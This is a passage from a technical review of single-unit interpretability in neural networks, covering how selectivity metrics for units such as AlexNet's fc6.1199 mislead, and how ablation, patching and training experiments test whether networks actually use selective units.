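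Knauer and Rodner tested the best neuron–concept pair for each of four outcomes, and two of the pairs were significant. For transfers to intensive care, a neuron in the last layer had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations. For hospital admissions, a neuron in layer 8 had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents. The best pairs for the other two outcomes had selectivities of 0.53 and 0.30 and were not significant. Most neurons were neither salient nor selective, and Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no true grandmother cells.

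The p-values depend on independence assumptions that the data probably violate, because diagnoses occur together and neighbouring layers have related activations. The names are also doubtful. When a patient had a congenital malformation, the first neuron's activation was most closely related to recent intensive-care admissions, heart rate and an underactive thyroid. A neuron that tracks fragile patients in general might have much the same profile, and the significance test cannot distinguish it from one that tracks congenital malformations specifically.

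## Measuring how selective a unit is

A unit's error rates determine whether its name is accurate. Researchers measure selectivity in at least six ways, and the same unit can look like a nearly perfect detector or a nearly useless one depending on the measure.

Unit fc6.1199 in AlexNet is a good example. It is in the first fully connected layer, so it has one activation per photograph. In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (2019), Gale, Blything and colleagues ran AlexNet on about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. Of these, 1,241 show Monarch butterflies. Gale, Martin and colleagues applied more measures to the same unit in a longer study, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020).

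### Six measures of one unit

In the table, *a* is the unit's activation and μ its average.

| Measure | Formula | Question | fc6.1199 for Monarchs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional mean selectivity | (μ_class − μ_rest) / (μ_class + μ_rest) | How much higher is the average activation for the class? | 0.92 |
| Precision in the top 60 | class images among the 60 most activating / 60 | What do the strongest activations respond to? | 0.98 |
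| Recall at perfect precision | class images ranked above every other image / all class images | How much of the class can one find without a single mistake? | at most 0.05 |
| Informedness | recall + specificity − 1, at the best threshold | How well can one threshold separate the class from the rest? | 0.82 |
| AUROC | P(*a*_class > *a*_rest) + ½P(*a*_class = *a*_rest) | How often does a random class image score higher than a random other image? | about 0.92 |
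| Localist selectivity | lowest *a*_class − highest *a*_rest, or 0 if negative | Is there a gap between the class and everything else? | 0 |

Specificity is the share of images outside the class that stay below the threshold. It equals one minus the false-positive rate, so informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate. Informedness is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUROC in the table is estimated from counts given further down.

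### What an average hides

At a mean selectivity of 0.92, the average activation for Monarchs is 24 times the average for all other photographs. The Monarch average is 39.2, so the average for the other photographs must be about 1.6. But activations for individual Monarchs range from 0 to 95, and the most common value by far is 0, which occurs for 72 Monarchs, or 5.8 percent.

The formula also gives odd results in simple made-up cases. With ten classes of 100 images each, a unit that is active for exactly one image gets the maximum score of 1, because its average activation for the other nine classes is zero. A unit that is active for all 100 images in one class, and only those, gets the same score. But a unit with an activation of 0.9 for every image in one class and 0.8 for all the others scores only 0.1/1.7, or about 0.06, even though a threshold of 0.85 separates them perfectly.

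Real units have similar problems. Unit fc7.0, one layer further on, has a mean selectivity of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the 100 images that activate it most is orangutans, at 14 percent. In that layer, 1,487 units have a mean selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 have a top-60 precision above 0.9. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained networks to make their units more or less selective, as measured by this kind of index. When they pushed hard for selectivity in one network, the index and precision no longer consistently rose together. They suggest that a unit can maximise the index just by being inactive most of the time, which does not maximise precision.

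### 59 butterflies out of 1,241

Precision among the top images comes from Zhou and colleagues, who in 2015 called a unit an object detector if more than 75 percent of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same thing. Their raters judged the relevant patch of each image, whereas Gale and colleagues used the ImageNet labels. Monarchs make up 59 of the 60 photographs that activate fc6.1199 most, so it easily qualifies as an object detector.

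But the 59 Monarchs in the top 60 images are only about 5 percent of the 1,241 in the collection. If the threshold were set just below those 60 images, almost every image that activated the unit would show a Monarch, but the unit would miss about 95 percent of them. Top-image precision doesn't measure this because it doesn't depend on how many Monarchs the collection contains. If there had been only 59, a unit with the same score would have been an excellent detector.

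Recall at perfect precision, at the other extreme, is the fraction of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class does. For fc6.1199, an image from another class must appear within the top 60, so the score is at most 59/1,241. The highest score in AlexNet's hidden layers was 8 percent, for unit fc7.255, which also responds to Monarchs.

A single mislabelled photograph at the top could reduce this score to zero. Even the output units, which determine the network's answer, average only about 5 percent before the softmax. The softmax compares each class with its competitors and raises the average to about 80 percent. In a test where the network classified every photograph correctly, the output unit for goldfinches scored 8.4 percent before the softmax and 95.2 percent after it. A low score is therefore weak evidence against a unit. Gale and colleagues (2019)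 themselves conclude that this measure is too narrow.

### Why nearly every activation is a false positive

A lower threshold finds more butterflies, but it also lets in more of the 720,295 other photographs. The table shows what happens as the threshold falls. The third row uses illustrative values, a recall of 0.92 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, which fit the published informedness of 0.82. The other rows follow from published counts.

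| Threshold | Monarchs above it | Others above it | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 59 | 1 | 5% | under 0.001% | 98% |
| Top 100 | 95 | 5 | 8% | under 0.001% | 95% |
| Best informedness | 1,142 | 72,030 | 92% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Anything above zero | 1,169 | over 120,000 | 94% | 17% | about 1% |

At the threshold with the best informedness, the calculation is

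hits: 0.92 × 1,241 ≈ 1,142,

false positives: 0.10 × 720,295 ≈ 72,030,

precision: 1,142 / (1,142 + 72,030) ≈ 0.016.

A false-positive rate of 10 percent sounds tolerable, but there are 580 other photographs for every Monarch, and 10 percent of 580 is 58. In general, with base rate π, recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*,

precision = π*R* / [π*R* + (1 − π)*F*].

If the collection had contained equal numbers of Monarchs and other photographs, the unit's precision at the same threshold would have been 0.92/1.02, or 90 percent. For precision to reach 50 percent on the real collection with the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 0.16 percent.

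The unit is still informative. The chance that a photograph shows a Monarch is 1 in 581 overall and about 1 in 64 when the unit's activation exceeds the threshold. That could be useful for choosing which photographs to look at first, but it does not justify concluding that a photograph shows a Monarch.

Informedness and AUROC don't depend on the base rate, so they don't show the problem. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.92, which most people would consider very good. AUROC's independence from the base rate also explains how neurons in Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests could have respectable AUROCs for phrases that never appeared in the text that activated them most. Martin (2021), one of Gale's co-authors, left AUROC out of the comparison in his thesis, *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, because preliminary tests had shown it to be unreliable when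 classes differed in size.

Martin also describes a unit, one of 4,096 in a language model trained on product reviews, that could classify reviews as positive or negative with 92.3 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. If its errors are evenly split, its informedness is about 0.85, only slightly higher than that of fc6.1199. But its precision is about 92 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for fc6.1199, because about half of reviews are positive.

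Accuracy would be even more misleading for rare classes. A unit that never activated would be 99.8 percent accurate at detecting Monarchs in these photographs.

Gale and colleagues (2020) report a "false alarm rate" above 99 percent for fc6.1199. They define this rate as the share of images outside the class that activate the unit above the threshold, which would be about 10 percent here. The number they report is actually the share of activations that are false, or one minus precision. A reader relying on their definition would think the unit was active for almost every photograph in ImageNet.

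The study's counts also imply a slightly lower number. Recall cannot exceed 94.2 percent at any useful threshold because 72 Monarchs have an activation of zero. With an informedness of 0.82, the false-positive rate is then at most about 12.2 percent, and at most about 98.7 percent of activations are false. The same reasoning gives a maximum of about 98 percent for the unit with the highest informedness in the study, 0.91, which also responds to Monarchs. These corrections are too small to affect the argument.

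### Disagreement beyond AlexNet

The measures also rank networks differently by how selective their units are. Martin trained small networks on three datasets and measured 9,547 units. Mean selectivity averaged 0.81 per unit in networks that classified handwritten digits and 0.76 in networks that sorted irises into three species from measurements of their petals and sepals. The order was reversed for informedness, which averaged 0.68 for digits and 0.96 for irises.

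Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, found similar disagreement about faces in a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. Up to 20 percent of units counted as face-selective under an index that requires a unit to respond about twice as strongly to faces as to other things, but at most 3 percent did under three statistical tests. When the researchers reduced each convolutional channel to one number, one of those three tests selected the most channels, up to 35 percent. Yet with equal numbers of channels chosen by each measure, they could identify individual faces from the channels' activations about equally well. The choice of measure therefore matters less for a group of channels than for a claim about one unit.

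The selectivity score that Knauer and Rodner used on hospital records also depends on which concepts the researcher tests and how many. Since the score is a share of a total over all concepts, a neuron with no special link to any of them gets 1/*C* on average when there are *C* concepts, which is 0.04 with 24 concepts and 0.33 with three. A neuron that responded equally to butterflies and French text could score close to 1 for butterflies if French was not on the list.

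In three other networks, Gale and colleagues also examined the three units with the highest scores for "bus" on Network Dissection, the labelling method of Bau and colleagues. The units had top-60 precisions of 0, 0.27 and 0.53 for ImageNet's bus classes. The first unit's activation averaged 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for everything else, yet none of the 60 photographs that activated it most had a bus label. These precisions probably understate the units' selectivity a little, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, and a street scene with some other label may well contain a bus. Network Dissection used images in which people had labelled many objects.

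### A wing pattern instead of a butterfly

The class label may be the wrong standard for fc6.1199, because the unit may not be a butterfly detector. It might detect a part or a texture, such as black lines on orange, that Monarchs usually have and many other things sometimes have. Martin distinguishes class selectivity from feature selectivity for this reason. In a network that sorts pictures of cats, dogs and mice, a unit might respond to every collar and nothing else. It would detect collars perfectly but would be a poor detector for any of the three animals.

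Gale and colleagues (2020) accept part of this. They write that the unit responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes. They argue that "object detector" is the wrong name for such a unit, and the counts support this.

Classes in this collection average about 720 photographs, so the 72,030 false positives equal about a hundred classes' worth of images. Changing the label from "Monarch" to "butterfly" or even "insect" is therefore unlikely to account for them all. Whatever activates the unit at that threshold must be common across much of ImageNet.

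The objection is impossible to refute unless the feature is defined, because any unit detects "whatever activates this unit" with perfect precision and recall. To test it, a researcher could define the pattern in writing and ask people who cannot see the activations to mark it in photographs sampled from the whole range of activations, including zero. If the unit detects the pattern, most of the false positives should contain it, and most of the 72 Monarchs with zero activation should lack it. The researcher could also edit the images. Recolouring a Monarch's wings without changing their shape should lower the activation, and putting the wing pattern on a cushion should raise it.

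Martin points out that such tests take a lot of work, since somebody has to label every feature and no list of features is ever complete. Combinations add to the work, because even 20 candidate features form 190 pairs. With that many candidates, one may fit well by chance, so the best fit needs to be tested on new photographs.

Gale and colleagues showed volunteers sets of 100 images, each set synthesised to activate one unit strongly, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. For 59 percent of output units, at least 80 percent of volunteers said yes. The same was true for only 3 percent of units in the layer that contains fc6.1199. When volunteers did agree about a unit in that layer, the object they named matched the class of the unit's most activating photograph in only about 23 percent of cases. This is good evidence that few units in the layer represent whole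 objects, but they could still represent textures, because the researchers had told volunteers to answer "no" when the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

### Localist units in small recurrent networks

Localist selectivity is the strictest measure because it requires every member of the class to activate the unit more than anything outside the class does. Gale and colleagues found no units in AlexNet's hidden layers that met this standard. However, in 2014 Jeffrey Bowers, a co-author of both AlexNet papers, and other colleagues had reported many such units in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry information from each step to the next.

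According to Martin's account, Bowers and colleagues studied networks with 200 hidden units that read lists of up to seven three-letter words and had to name every word. They called a unit localist if its activation for a class differed from its activation for everything else by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. One unit had a gap of 0.9 for the word "gus". In networks trained on lists of seven words from a vocabulary of 30, an average of 21 words had a unit of their own. With 300 words, there were more words than units, and the localist units responded to letters instead. Networks trained on single words had no such units, those trained on lists of three had about six, and those trained on lists of five or seven had 28.

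Bowers and colleagues explained this by the need to hold several things in memory at once. Suppose one unit represents a triangle, another a square, a third the top of the picture and a fourth the bottom. A triangle above a square activates all four units, and so does a square above a triangle, so the network cannot tell the two pictures apart. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe. Giving each word or letter its own unit avoids it, and networks trained on longer lists should be more likely to learn such units. AlexNet processes one picture at a time, so on this account it has less need for localist units. Gale and colleagues find the explanation plausible but note that the recurrent networks were also far smaller.

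The small-vocabulary task also made it much easier for a unit to qualify as localist. A unit for one word has to separate a single unvarying input from 29 others. A Monarch unit in AlexNet would have to respond more strongly to every one of 1,241 different Monarch photographs than to any of 720,295 others.

Martin tried to reproduce the result and could not. His networks learned the task, but none of their units reached a gap of 0.5, and longer lists did not produce more selective units. The highest score in all his experiments, just under 0.5 for one word, came from an untrained network. Selectivity depended strongly on the size of the random starting weights, and Bowers and colleagues had used large ones. Martin's networks did not learn with the original training method, so this was not an exact replication. His results make it doubtful that memory demands produced the original selective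 units, though those units may well have been as selective as reported.

Even a unit with a clear gap may have a misleading name. Bowers and colleagues measured their units on single words, as if each word came first in a list. When Martin measured every position, only about a third of the selective units in his first experiment responded to the same word or letter at all of them. In a 2016 study, Bowers and colleagues removed letter units one at a time, and the networks failed on an average of only 25 percent of the words containing the letter, so other units must also have carried information about that letter.

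### A short reporting standard

Anyone who claims that a unit detects something should report enough for others to predict the unit's mistakes. They should measure the unit on natural data in which the concept is about as common as it will be in use, and report that base rate. The data should also include examples that the network gets wrong. Gale and colleagues left these out, which removed about 40 percent of the photographs.

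The report should show the full range of activations, including zeros, for both the concept and everything else. A plot of all 1,241 Monarchs shows the activations that a plot of only the top 60 leaves out.

The researcher should fix the threshold on one set of data and measure errors on another. Maximum informedness uses whichever threshold works best on the data being scored, so it slightly overstates how selective a unit is, and more so if the researcher has also picked the best of many units. An alarm in live use needs a fixed threshold anyway.

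A report should give precision and recall for the same threshold. For fc6.1199, precision is 98 percent and recall is 5 percent at one threshold, while at a lower one precision is about 1.6 percent and recall is 92 percent, so it would be wrong to report 98 percent precision with 92 percent recall. Adding the false-positive rate lets readers recalculate precision for their own data. In a butterfly house where half the photographs show Monarchs, for example, the lower threshold might work quite well, provided that the false-positive rate is no higher for the other butterflies there than in the original data.

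## Testing whether the model uses the unit

Among the Monarch photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, 72 had an activation of zero in unit fc6.1199, so the network can recognise at least some Monarchs without the unit's contribution. For the other 1,169, AlexNet's error rates don't show whether it relies on the unit. To find out, a researcher has to change the unit's activation, known as an intervention, while keeping the photograph the same, then run the rest of the network and see how the output changes. The result depends a good deal on the new activation value.

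### What to put in the unit's place

A hypothetical butterfly unit has an activation of 6 on the 5 percent of photographs that show a butterfly and 0 on the rest, so its average activation is 0.3. The network is processing a photograph of a butterfly.

| Intervention | New value | What a change in the output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The output depends on the unit being active |
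| Mean ablation | 0.3 | The output depends on the unit departing from its average |
| Resampled ablation | The value from a random photograph: usually 0, occasionally 6 | The output depends on what the unit carries about this photograph |
| Patching | The value from a chosen photograph, such as the same flower with a moth on it | The output depends on how the unit's activation differs between the butterfly and the moth |
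| Scaling | 3 or 12, for example | The output follows the unit down or up |

Zero ablation suits the butterfly unit, which is already at zero on 95 percent of the photographs. Another unit might stay close to 10 on every input and carry its information in small fluctuations. Setting that unit to zero would give later layers a value they never received in training, and the output could change drastically for reasons unrelated to the information. Mean ablation works better for such a unit. It is awkward for the butterfly unit because the mean, 0.3, is a value the unit never takes, so mean ablation changes its activation on every photograph. This may be why *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found mean ablation more damaging than zero ablation in the image classifiers it tested.

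Resampling always inserts a value that the unit actually takes. But that value can still be impossible in combination with the values of other units, for example when the butterfly unit is at 0 while units for wings and antennae are highly active. A single draw is also weak evidence, so the researcher has to average over many.

Patching is a narrower test and can run in two directions. Copying the unit's value for the moth into the network's run on the butterfly photograph tests whether the network needs the unit to answer "butterfly". Copying the other way tests whether the unit is enough to produce that answer. If the network answers "butterfly" only when two units are both active, it needs each of them and neither is enough alone. Huang and colleagues patched activations between sentences about different years. Hu and colleagues point out that the results vary with how the researcher alters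 the input and measures the effect. A unit that matters when a moth replaces the butterfly may not matter when a beetle does, so a report on patching has to name the replacement.

Scaling a unit's activation shows whether its effect on the output grows with the activation, which is why researchers have also used this test on neurons linked to hallucination in language models. A steady rise in the output is good evidence that the unit controls it, as long as the activation stays within its normal range.

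### Spare copies and repairs

Removing a unit can have no effect even when the model uses it. Suppose two butterfly units each have an activation of 1, and a later layer adds them and caps the sum at 1. Removing either unit leaves the result at 1, but removing both takes it to 0, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Single removals can also overstate a unit's contribution. If the later layer instead subtracts 1 from the sum and applies a ReLU, removing either unit takes the result from 1 to 0. Each unit then seems responsible for the whole effect, so the effects of single removals can't be read as shares of a total.

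It is better to remove groups of units as well as single units, as Arora and colleagues did with neuron circuits in a language model, because the choice can reverse the conclusion. *Selectivity considered harmful* reports that a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues found no benefit from selectivity when they removed units one at a time, but some benefit when they removed many together.

The number of spare copies depends partly on training. Dropout, a common technique, switches off random units during training, which favours networks that keep copies. Morcos and colleagues used dropout to train networks on handwritten digits, some with the correct labels and some with shuffled ones. Both kinds lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share that dropout had switched off in training. Beyond that, the networks that had memorised shuffled labels got worse much faster.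 A network's tolerance for losing a few units may therefore come from its training method and reveal little about those units.

Later layers can also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose a component adds 2 points to the score of the correct answer. When a researcher removes it, a later component raises its contribution from 0.5 to 1.7, so the score falls by only 0.8. If the researcher held the later component at 0.5, the score would fall by the full 2 points, which is what the removed component contributes in normal operation. The 0.8-point drop is the net effect of removing it. Hu and colleagues cite work by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda in which the amount of self-repair after the removal of an attention head varied from input to input, so an average over many inputs can conceal large effects on some of them.

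### What to compare the damage with

Removing parts of a network usually does some damage, so the size of the damage means little without a comparison. The simplest comparison is to remove the same number of random units from the same layer, preferably with the same average activity, because removing a unit that is nearly always silent has almost no effect. Huang and colleagues used this comparison to show that GPT-4's descriptions were little help in finding influential neurons.

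Researchers can test whether a network's own units are special by comparing the effects of removing single units and removing random directions. To remove a random direction, they randomly rotate the space of a layer's activations, set one coordinate to zero, and rotate back, which changes every unit slightly. If removing single units does no more harm to particular classes than removing random directions, there is no reason to study single units rather than arbitrary mixtures of them.

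Testing unrelated tasks is also important. If removing a butterfly unit harms the network's recognition of trucks as much as its recognition of butterflies, the unit does something more general than its name implies. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) includes a test of this kind on a model with brain-like regions of similar units. The researchers suppressed the regions selective for faces, bodies, scenes and objects in turn, and measured how well the model identified faces each time. They conclude that the face-selective units are necessary for recognising faces. They also forced the face units on, which biased the model towards faces whatever the picture showed. This is strong evidence that the model uses the region, but it does not show that any single unit in it matters.

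### Selective units and overall accuracy

The best-known dispute about selective units began with a 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues. They removed units one at a time from three image classifiers and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity, using the formula that gives fc6.1199 a score of 0.92 for Monarchs. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost uncorrelated (0.095). In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage.

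The negative figure needs care because mixing the layers together would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within every layer. In this network, selectivity rose with depth, while removing a unit did more damage in early layers. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early ones, and the later layers showed no relationship. These results still count against treating selectivity as a sign of importance.

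They went further and suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, and that studying them might mislead researchers. They based this partly on the finding that batch normalization, a training technique that usually improves networks, reduced selectivity. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) is consistent with this. It examines the layer of AlexNet that contains fc6.1199 and the layer after it, and reports that removing object-selective units improved classification.

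All of this concerns selectivity for whole classes. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features, such as a wing pattern.

### One class out of 365

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) accepted the result but argued that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They studied a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

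Overall accuracy averages over 365 classes with equal numbers of test images, so the drops in those two classes lower it by only (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points. Even losing a class completely would lower it by at most 0.27 points, so overall accuracy can hardly reveal the effect of a specialised unit.

Zhou and colleagues removed units from the last convolutional layer. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, for waterfalls, when they removed a waterfall unit.

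Picking out the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage somewhat. Suppose removing units had no systematic effect but randomly changed whether 5 percent of images were classified correctly, as often for the better as for the worse. With 200 test images per class, a typical class's accuracy would move by about 1.6 points, and the worst-hit of the 365 classes would lose nearly 5. For the ImageNet networks in the study, with 1,000 classes and only 50 test images each, the worst-hit class would lose about 10. A drop of 23 or 50 points is much larger than this, but some of the smaller drops may be noise.

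Zhou and colleagues also ran better controls than this calculation. Removing random directions lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing the network's own units did. They also removed several units together, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of units made a negligible difference.

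Removing more selective units also tended to cause larger drops in accuracy on the worst-hit class. But selectivity was less useful for predicting which class that would be. A simple classifier given a unit's selectivity for every class identified the worst-hit one in 38 percent of cases, which is far above chance with 365 classes. Removing a bedroom-selective unit may therefore most reduce accuracy on some other kind of room.

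The two results are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues say, but theirs is more useful to somebody reading a single unit, because a unit that detects beds would not be expected to help the network recognise waterfalls. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, also found that removing the units selective for one domain, such as faces or scenes, impaired recognition selectively, and that different removals led to different deficits. Their networks had learned from images without labels. The Kempner Institute's *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity* presents this as evidence against the idea that recognising an object requires the whole population of units. One of its measures averages the change over the ten categories that each removal affected most, so it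 needs the same allowance for noise.

### Training against selectivity

Removing a unit from a finished network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who had led the 2018 study, therefore changed the training itself. Their networks minimised

loss = −Σ y_c log(ŷ_c) − αμ_SI.

The first part is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. Here y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network gives to class *c*. In the second part, μ_SI is the average selectivity of the units, taken within each convolutional layer and then across layers. A negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up. The table shows results for ResNet18, an image classifier, on a reduced version of ImageNet.

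| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | no different from α = 0 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| 5 | above 0.35 | about 25% |

Lowering selectivity by more than a third slightly improved the network, and lowering it to a third of its normal level did no harm, but accuracy fell when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. Raising selectivity hurt the network at every strength tested. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

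The penalty applies to single units, so training might have moved the selectivity into combinations of many units. To check, the researchers looked for the combination with the highest possible selectivity. In most of the network, even this maximum fell as the penalty grew. In the last two convolutional layers it stayed about the same, which makes sense because those layers are close to the output, which has to separate the classes.

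This is the best evidence that a network can work well without class-selective units, but it does not show that an ordinary network ignores the ones it has. The index also underrates units that detect a feature common to many classes, such as wheels. If a unit is equally active for half of the classes and silent for the rest, its score is about (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 0.33, which is below the average for the ordinary network in the table.

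### Useful in the first epoch

Networks keep learning selective units, which is odd if they can do without them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They tracked selectivity in ResNet-50, a larger classifier, over 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and then fell over the next few. In the last group of layers, it stayed high.

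The researchers then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers with an α of −20, much stronger than the values in the table. The network ended up clearly worse if the penalty applied from the start, but did almost as well as one without a penalty if it began after a single epoch. Ranadive and colleagues describe the selective units remaining in these layers as vestiges of early training. They suspect that the network is almost linear at first and that class-selective units provide a crude shortcut to the answer, though they leave open how this helps later learning.

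In their ablation experiments, removing the most selective units did more relative damage early in training than later, but in the early and middle layers, removing random units was worse at every stage. Selective units mattered more than random ones only in the last group of layers, where this held throughout training. The finished network is therefore more likely to use a butterfly unit near the output than an equally selective unit in the middle.

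Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, offer another reason for the weak link between selectivity and importance. For each class, they sorted the units in each layer of AlexNet into 16 equal groups by two properties: how much higher a unit's average activation was for that class than for other classes, and its average activation overall. They removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. Removing the group that was both the most selective and the most active did by far the most damage. For bookcases, removing it from one layer lowered the correct answer by nearly 300 places. The same group also had the largest effect in three other classifiers, although in two of those several other groups mattered as well.

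The selectivity index used by Morcos and colleagues is a ratio, so it ignores the size of a unit's activations. A unit that averages 0.02 for butterflies and zero for everything else gets a perfect score, and so does one that averages 20 for butterflies. Other things being equal, the second unit will have a thousand times more influence on the next layer, which helps explain their results.

Hayne and colleagues also trained linear probes on each group. The probes did well on groups that responded strongly to the class, and also on groups that responded more to everything else, because low activity is informative too. Deleting the groups that responded more to everything else did not impair the network's recognition of the class. A researcher could therefore use a probe to detect a bookcase from units that the network does not need to recognise one.

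### The 20 units behind a ski resort

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured the effect of removing units before identifying what those units detected. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt the network's performance on training images, then tested groups of them on new images. The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

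| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy on all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network only has to tell ski resorts from other places, so guessing gives 50 percent. Removing four of the 512 units eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over guessing, and removing 20 eliminated nearly all of it. With only those 20 units, the network was almost as accurate as with all 512. Results were similar on average over all 365 classes, where accuracy fell to 53.0 percent without the 20 most important units and by 3.6 points without the other 492.

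This is about the strongest evidence one can get that the model uses these units, since the effect was large, specific and measured on fresh images. But the units were chosen for importance before their names were examined, so the experiment shows that the most important units for ski resorts have sensible names, not that every unit named "snow" is important. Units that were important to many classes matched concepts better than units important to only one, so detectors for shared parts such as trees and snow are probably better candidates for readable indicators than a detector for one particular class.

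Adversarial attacks, which change an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the network give a wrong answer, provide additional evidence. One attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. It lowered the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and raised those of the bed, head and sofa units. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that mattered most for the true and false classes. The attack did not use the units' names, so this result is a useful independent check.

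### Removing trees and adding doors

Bau and colleagues did a second set of experiments on an image generator, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. A unit in a generator can only help produce a tree, not detect one, because the picture does not exist yet, so changing the unit directly tests what it controls. This time, the researchers named the units by comparing their activity with the objects in the finished pictures before changing the units.

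In a network that generates church scenes, removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the tree area by 53.3 percent over 10,000 pictures. The rest of the scene stayed much the same, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also produce trees.

The researchers also forced 20 door units to a high activation at chosen places. This usually produced a door on a building, in a size and style that suited the wall, but had almost no effect in the sky or on a tree. The units therefore control doors only where the rest of the scene allows one, so testing them in only one kind of place could underestimate or overestimate their effect.

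A window unit in another generator, which produces pictures of kitchens, shows the limits of reading a single unit. With the best simple threshold, the unit's activation predicted correctly in 78.2 percent of cases whether a picture would contain a large window. But the generator also produced many windows while the unit was inactive.

### Necessary for what?

A finding that units are "not necessary" is incomplete unless it specifies the task. Dipani and Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, found category-selective units in 35 artificial networks with the same test neuroscientists use to find face or scene areas in the brain. They then removed such units and report that the units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting activity in the matching human brain areas.

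Hu and colleagues cite Dipani and Murty's *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026), a fuller account of the research in the conference abstract, for the claim that selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance to the task. The abstract's removal tests don't address that claim, because they measure how well a network predicts brain scans. A unit could be useless for that and still be essential for telling a face from a clock. The abstract does support caution about giving artificial units the same labels as brain cells. For example, the face area in the human brain responds about equally to human and animal faces, and the artificial units did not reproduce this. Evidence that face cells matter to a monkey or a person is therefore weak evidence about the importance of a unit that merely passes the same selectivity test.

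### The sentiment neuron

The most famous example in language is the sentiment neuron, which Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever described in 2017. It is the unit in Martin's thesis that sorted reviews into positive and negative with 92.3 percent accuracy, although the network had learned only to predict text.

In 2019, Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest removed the sentiment unit from the network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe the effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment as minimal, and Hayne and colleagues call it negligible. *Selectivity considered harmful* uses the more guarded word "equivocal", and Ranadive and colleagues use "mixed". None of the four papers describes a large loss, so the other 4,095 units seem to have carried much of the same information.

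This network learned to predict text, not to classify reviews, so a fuller test would also check whether removing the neuron makes it worse at predicting the next words of an angry or a delighted review. If it did, the network would be using the neuron for prediction, even though a classifier could work without it.

The sentiment neuron is a good indicator of a text's sentiment, whether or not it affects what the model writes. But someone who wants to make a model's text more cheerful needs a unit that affects the output, and a high accuracy score is no evidence that a unit does. Conversely, some of the "Dallas" and "say Austin" neurons in Llama helped determine its answer even though they also responded to other things.

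If the network does not use a selective unit, the unit may stop working as an indicator after further training, without any loss in the model's performance. Leavitt and Morcos trained good classifiers with hardly any class-selective units, so a researcher who finds no butterfly unit cannot conclude that the network overlooks butterflies.

### Predictions that could fail

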